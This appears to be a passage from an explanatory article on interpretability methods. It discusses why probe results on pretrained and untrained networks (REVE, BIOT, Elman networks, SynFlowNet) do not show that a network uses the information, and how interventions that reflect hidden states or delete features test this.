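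The same pretrained network, REVE, gained 10.2 points on CHB-MIT and lost 9.7 on CAUEEG. The loss doesn't necessarily mean that pretraining destroyed relevant information. On CAUEEG, the readout was nonlinear and used only 50 summary dimensions, and the network received signals in volts, without the rescaling applied to CHB-MIT. The pretrained weights may have been poorly matched to such small inputs. Zare used three random copies of REVE and claims no statistical significance. With three copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, so the results couldn't have been significant.

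BIOT's result on Alzheimer's disease shows why a random-label control can't replace an untrained network. The score was 83.6 with the real diagnoses. It fell to about 50 when the diagnoses were shuffled among participants, and none of 100 shuffles reached 83.6. The readout therefore depended on the real diagnoses, but it did just as well when the network's weights were random.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

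Even a large and significant gap between the trained and untrained networks shows only that training made a label easier to read, and the network may never use that label. Training might create a direction that encodes the label as a by-product of something else, with no effect on the output layer or later updates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a mismatch between what a readout measures and what researchers claim, and cites 2021 work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which readouts recovered features that the network did not need for its task.

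To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change it and observe what happens. For a readout with weights $v$ and constant $c$, the smallest change that reverses the score is

$$h' = h - \frac{2\,(v \cdot h + c)}{\|v\|^2}\,v,$$

which reflects the hidden state across the hyperplane. The network then reads the rest of the string from $h'$. If it uses this direction to track parity, all its later answers should flip. A push of the same length in a random direction should have much less effect.

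The intervention has to change only the part of the hidden state that the readout identifies. Replacing the entire state with one from another string would prove nothing. The hidden state is all that an Elman network retains of the past, so the network would continue as if it had read the other string. Even with a change this limited to the identified part, the reflected state may be unlike any that the network normally produces, and the network's behaviour there may not be typical.

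Deleting information is a weaker test than changing it. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Because $B$ still carries the input, setting $A$ to 0 never changes the output, and $A$ appears unused. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output. A recurrent network that stores a symbol in two directions could produce the same false negative.

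Altering the hidden states has to change the network's behaviour, not just the score of another readout. A S and colleagues split SynFlowNet's internal vectors into 1,024 features and deleted them one at a time. The strongest deletions reduced a readout's score on the targeted property 8 to 23 times as much as on the other properties. But the team did not run the network on the altered vectors to generate molecules, so they do not claim that it uses these features.

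Intervening on hidden states doesn't show that training created the information either. In a reservoir, random weights produce the differences between hidden states that the output layer uses, so reversing those differences would change the network's answers too.
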